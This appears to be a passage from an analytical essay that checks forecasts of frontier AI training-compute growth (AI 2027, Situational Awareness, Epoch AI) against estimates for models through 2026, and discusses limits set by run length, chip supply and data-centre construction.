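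The two scenarios differ by a factor of ten, and Epoch's range lies between them. AI 2027 implies that training compute grows 5.6x a year from GPT-4 to Agent-2. Most of the excess over Epoch's rate comes from the scenario's starting level, since Agent-0 finishes training in May 2025 with 1e27 FLOP. Growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 would have produced a run of about 7e26 FLOP by then.

An error in the GPT-4 estimate would shift the first three figures by the same factor but would not change the Agent-2 figure, which Dean calculated from chips. If GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Epoch estimates, the 5x projection would exceed AI 2027's figure.

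### Would slower compute growth slow progress?

All these forecasts assume that more compute makes AI more capable. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to quantify this relationship in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured capability by *time horizon*, a metric from the research group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

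Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A for algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

In the second, algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Compute therefore contributes both through training and through the research that improves algorithms. If time horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, as the data to 2025 suggested, their growth is proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute, measured in orders of magnitude per year, would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

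Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share algorithms but differ in size. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, with some levelling off among the largest models. The researchers estimated that, with the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. By that estimate, compute growth of 4–5x a year would by itself multiply time horizons by 1.9–2.1 each year. Time horizons actually grew 3.3x a year, so better algorithms have to account for the rest.

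They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

These results concern a company's total research compute, including experiments, whereas Sevilla and Roldán counted the compute used in single training runs. The model also assumes that AI researchers can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, which rules out the runaway progress in AI 2027. When Whitfill and colleagues let human labour contribute to research, halving compute growth still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%.

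The more serious objection is that in 2024 and 2025 time horizons began to double about every four months, or grow 8x a year. Under strict proportionality, compute growth would have had to jump from 4x a year to about 11x to produce that, but OpenAI's capacity was growing only 3x a year. The speed-up also undermines the derivation, which assumes that time horizons grow at a constant rate.

Reinforcement learning may explain the difference. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested that companies began to expand reinforcement learning rapidly in 2024, from a small base. The compute used for it could then grow much faster than total training compute. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of the total, its compute can grow only as fast as the total does, and Kokotajlo expected progress to slow towards its earlier pace.

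If he is right, Whitfill and colleagues' rule could still hold over the long run, but the gain from the fast years would remain. After two years of doubling every four months, time horizons would be about six times as long as if they had doubled every seven months, a difference equal to 18 months of progress at the old rate. So compute growth is a poor guide to capabilities over a year or two, when a new training method can matter more, but it is more useful for judging how long fast progress can last.

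### Revised compute inputs

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model projects slower growth in the leading company's compute and workforce than its earlier AI 2027 forecast did, which delays the predicted arrival of superhuman AI programmers by about a year. In total, the median forecast moved five years on comparable settings, from January 2027 to December 2031. The largest part of that shift, about two years, comes from changes in how the model treats automated research.

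The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) left the compute inputs unchanged from December, although one of its authors had come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure. It estimates real progress at roughly 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. It also calls the idea that a single number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

The AI Futures Project appears to be preparing a larger revision. According to *Compute Forecast*, part of Europe 2031's scenario about Europe's place in AI, the project's forthcoming work shows growth in world AI compute slowing from about 2.2x a year now to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Europe 2031 measures compute by the power that data centres draw, so more efficient chips would add to these rates. At the 1.28x yearly improvement in efficiency that Epoch found for 2010–2024,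 computing capacity would grow about 1.6x a year in 2031. To keep training compute growing 4x a year at that point, the leading company would have to increase its share of world capacity, or the length of its runs, by 2.5x every year. A company that began with 20% of the world's capacity and kept its runs the same length would need all of it in less than two years.

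## Has the growth continued since May 2024?

Training compute kept growing at more than 4x a year until at least July 2025. There is less public data after that, and it is consistent with either continued growth of about 4x a year or a marked slowdown.

### The largest known runs

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's database above 1e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6e26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5e26 FLOP. In a September 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though other entries in that summary were out of date.

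Sevilla and Roldán tested their trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3e23 FLOP in May 2020. The same test for Grok 4, 5.1 years after GPT-3, gives:

(5e26 ÷ 3e23)^(1/5.1) ≈ 4.3x a year

Most of those years came before May 2024, so this partly repeats what Sevilla and Roldán already knew. Gemini Ultra, the largest model in their data, is a better starting point. Grok 4 used ten times as much compute 19 months later, which is also growth of 4.3x a year.

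The Grok 4 figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on details about Grok 3 and xAI's often vague public statements. At 1e15 FLOP/s per chip, 5e26 FLOP implies utilisation of about 56%, a little above the usual range. Either xAI did some of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast, or the true total is somewhat lower. Even if Grok 4 used half the estimated compute, growth since GPT-3 would still be 3.7x a year.

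Epoch AI still reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. The 90% interval in the September summary is 4x to 6x. Epoch estimates this rate by fitting a trend to the five largest models at each date. The trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, but Grok 4 used only about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3, probably because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. A six-year fit also changes little when growth speeds up or slows down in the last year or two, especially if the newest models have no compute estimates.

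### GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training much more useful. In Epoch's rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match a model that previously needed $200 million of pre-training.

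OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but experiments on larger models take more time and compute, and good post-training data takes time to collect. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors such as Anthropic, whose models were consistently ahead at coding.

Chips were also in short supply. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months, and OpenAI also needed GPUs to run experiments and serve users.

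Epoch expected GPT-5 to be an exception to the growth trend. By one estimate, developers could increase reasoning compute tenfold every four months. If reasoning compute started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and any large increase in post-training after that would greatly increase the total. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

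The prediction appears to have been right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes its training run as the largest in the company's history, with pre-training on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said these were Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive suggested that the next run might use 400,000.

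Neither report gives a FLOP total, but the hardware formula gives a rough one. Each chip performs about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation over three months:

100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.30 × 7.9e6 ≈ 6e26 FLOP

Six months of training would double that, and 8-bit arithmetic could double it again, to 2.4e27. GPT-6 therefore probably used more compute than Grok 4. It used roughly 30 to 110 times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI had previously increased compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT, so compute grew at most about as much over the two generations from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it used to grow in one.

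### What the 2026 models imply

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 without disclosing its training compute. An informal estimate on an online forum, based on the hardware that was probably available, puts it at about 1.3e27 FLOP. The table shows the growth rate each candidate for the largest run would imply.

| Largest run | Date | FLOP | Yearly growth since GPT-3 | Yearly growth since Gemini Ultra |
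|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 4.7x | 6.3x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 4.3x | 4.3x |
| Claude Mythos 5 (informal estimate) | June 2026 | 1.3e27 | 4.0x | 3.7x |
| GPT-6 Astra (calculation above) | September 2026 | 6e26–2.4e27 | 3.4–4.2x | 2.5–4.1x |
| Grok 4, if still the record | December 2026 | 5e26 | 3.1x | 2.2x |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, given the size of the GPT-6 cluster. But growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would have led to a run of about 2.5e27 FLOP by December 2026, and growth of 5x a year to about 1.1e28 FLOP. No public estimate is close to the second figure.

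Better disclosure of training compute would settle whether the growth has continued. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that it had limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. In mid-2025, it had already listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 1e25 FLOP, but eight of them had no compute figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

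Training compute is hard to estimate from benchmark scores. The scores are a poor guide for reasoning models, and better algorithms make a new model look as if it used more compute than it did. Epoch's list gives GPT-4.5 6.4e25 FLOP, imputed from benchmarks. But Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which at 30% utilisation gives a higher figure, between 9e25 and 4e26 FLOP.

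Estimates then have to rely on information about chips and training time, which some companies share more freely than others. xAI has discussed its clusters publicly, so the known record may partly reflect which companies disclose more. Uneven disclosure also means nobody can yet check Epoch's May 2025 projection that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

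### The largest models and the best ones

The 4–5x trend describes the largest models, which are not always the most capable. In September 2025, 2.5 years after GPT-4, Epoch AI observed that most state-of-the-art models had used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 3x over that period is about 1.6x a year, so extrapolating the frontier trend from GPT-4 would have overestimated these models' compute by a factor of about ten or more. Grok 4 had used over 20 times as much compute as GPT-4, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

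Counting only the final run also leaves out much of what companies spend on development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million, or 8% of that, at the midpoints of Epoch's ranges for its chips, training time and rental price. Epoch put OpenAI's research and training budget at about $9 billion for 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

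Developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch leaves open whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute that trained the large one.

### Scoring the two forecasts

Situational Awareness assumed growth of 3.2x a year. Starting from GPT-4, that rate can be compared with Epoch's estimates for four models from 2025:

| Model | Release in 2025 | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Projection at 3.2x a year |
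|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February | 4.6e26 | 1.9e26 |
| GPT-4.5 | February | 6.4e25 | 2.0e26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 1.5e26 | 2.6e26 |
| Grok 4 | July | 5e26 | 3.0e26 |

xAI's models were ahead of the projection and the other two were behind it. An audit posted online in June 2025, before Grok 4, made much the same comparison and judged the forecast roughly right. It has also held up since. The projection for September 2026 is 1.1e27 FLOP, in the middle of the range calculated above for GPT-6.

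Aschenbrenner also expected the largest training clusters to reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis now has 1.5 million, although no developer is known to have used that many for one training run.

AI 2027 has so far overestimated training compute. Its fictional company finishes training Agent-0 in May 2025 with 1e27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4. It finishes training Agent-1 in February 2026 with 4e27 FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4 and three times the informal estimate for Claude Mythos 5. A real company could have secretly trained a model that large, but the GPT-6 cluster makes this less likely for OpenAI.

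Dean's forecast of the number of chips was much more accurate. His inputs for Agent-1 give the leading company about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. He seems to have overestimated how many of them go into one run. He assigned 650,000 to Agent-1 for eight months, based on a 40% share for training, the input he had called a best guess. The reported minimum for GPT-6 is 100,000 Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

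### Are the inputs growing fast enough?

A training run can grow because it uses more chips, faster chips or more time. Epoch AI estimated how much each contributed for frontier models since 2018:

- the number of chips grew 1.69x a year
- the length of runs grew 1.53x
- the speed of each chip grew 1.41x

These multiply to about 3.6x, somewhat below the 4.2x measured directly, because many models lack data on one or more of the three.

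Run length is the contribution closest to its limit. For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 1.4x a year and estimated that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer that waits and starts later can overtake one that is still tied up in a very long run. On current trends, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, but the 90% interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing replaced it, growth of 4.5x a year would fall to:

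4.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.2x a year

Developers could make up the difference with more chips, and the largest sites have been growing quickly enough to help. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3x a year.

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that construction would soon slow this growth. A company can rent a small cluster almost at once. Buying $30 million to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. At OpenAI's growth rate at the time, 2.2x a year, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030,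 but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

The slowdown has not shown up in the leading companies' spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Some building schedules have shortened. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but its November 2026 dashboard shows the site reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

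Epoch allowed that training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if companies gave them a larger share of their compute. OpenAI had room to do this, since the GPT-6 cluster, at about 250,000 H100-equivalents, was only about 15% of its total compute at the end of 2025.

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' spending. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, after about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Spending and computing power don't grow at exactly the same rate, because newer chips do more per dollar and tight supply raised rental prices by about 30% in early 2026. Still, a company whose compute grows faster than the world's must be taking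 a larger share of the total.

That share can't exceed 100%. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If they started from 20% and grew 4x a year while the world grew 3x, they would hold over 80% after five years. If the world's compute grew only 2.5x a year, in line with recent chip sales, they would need all of it by mid-2029. For their compute to keep growing 4x a year after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from a level Epoch expects to be around $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI itself starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.
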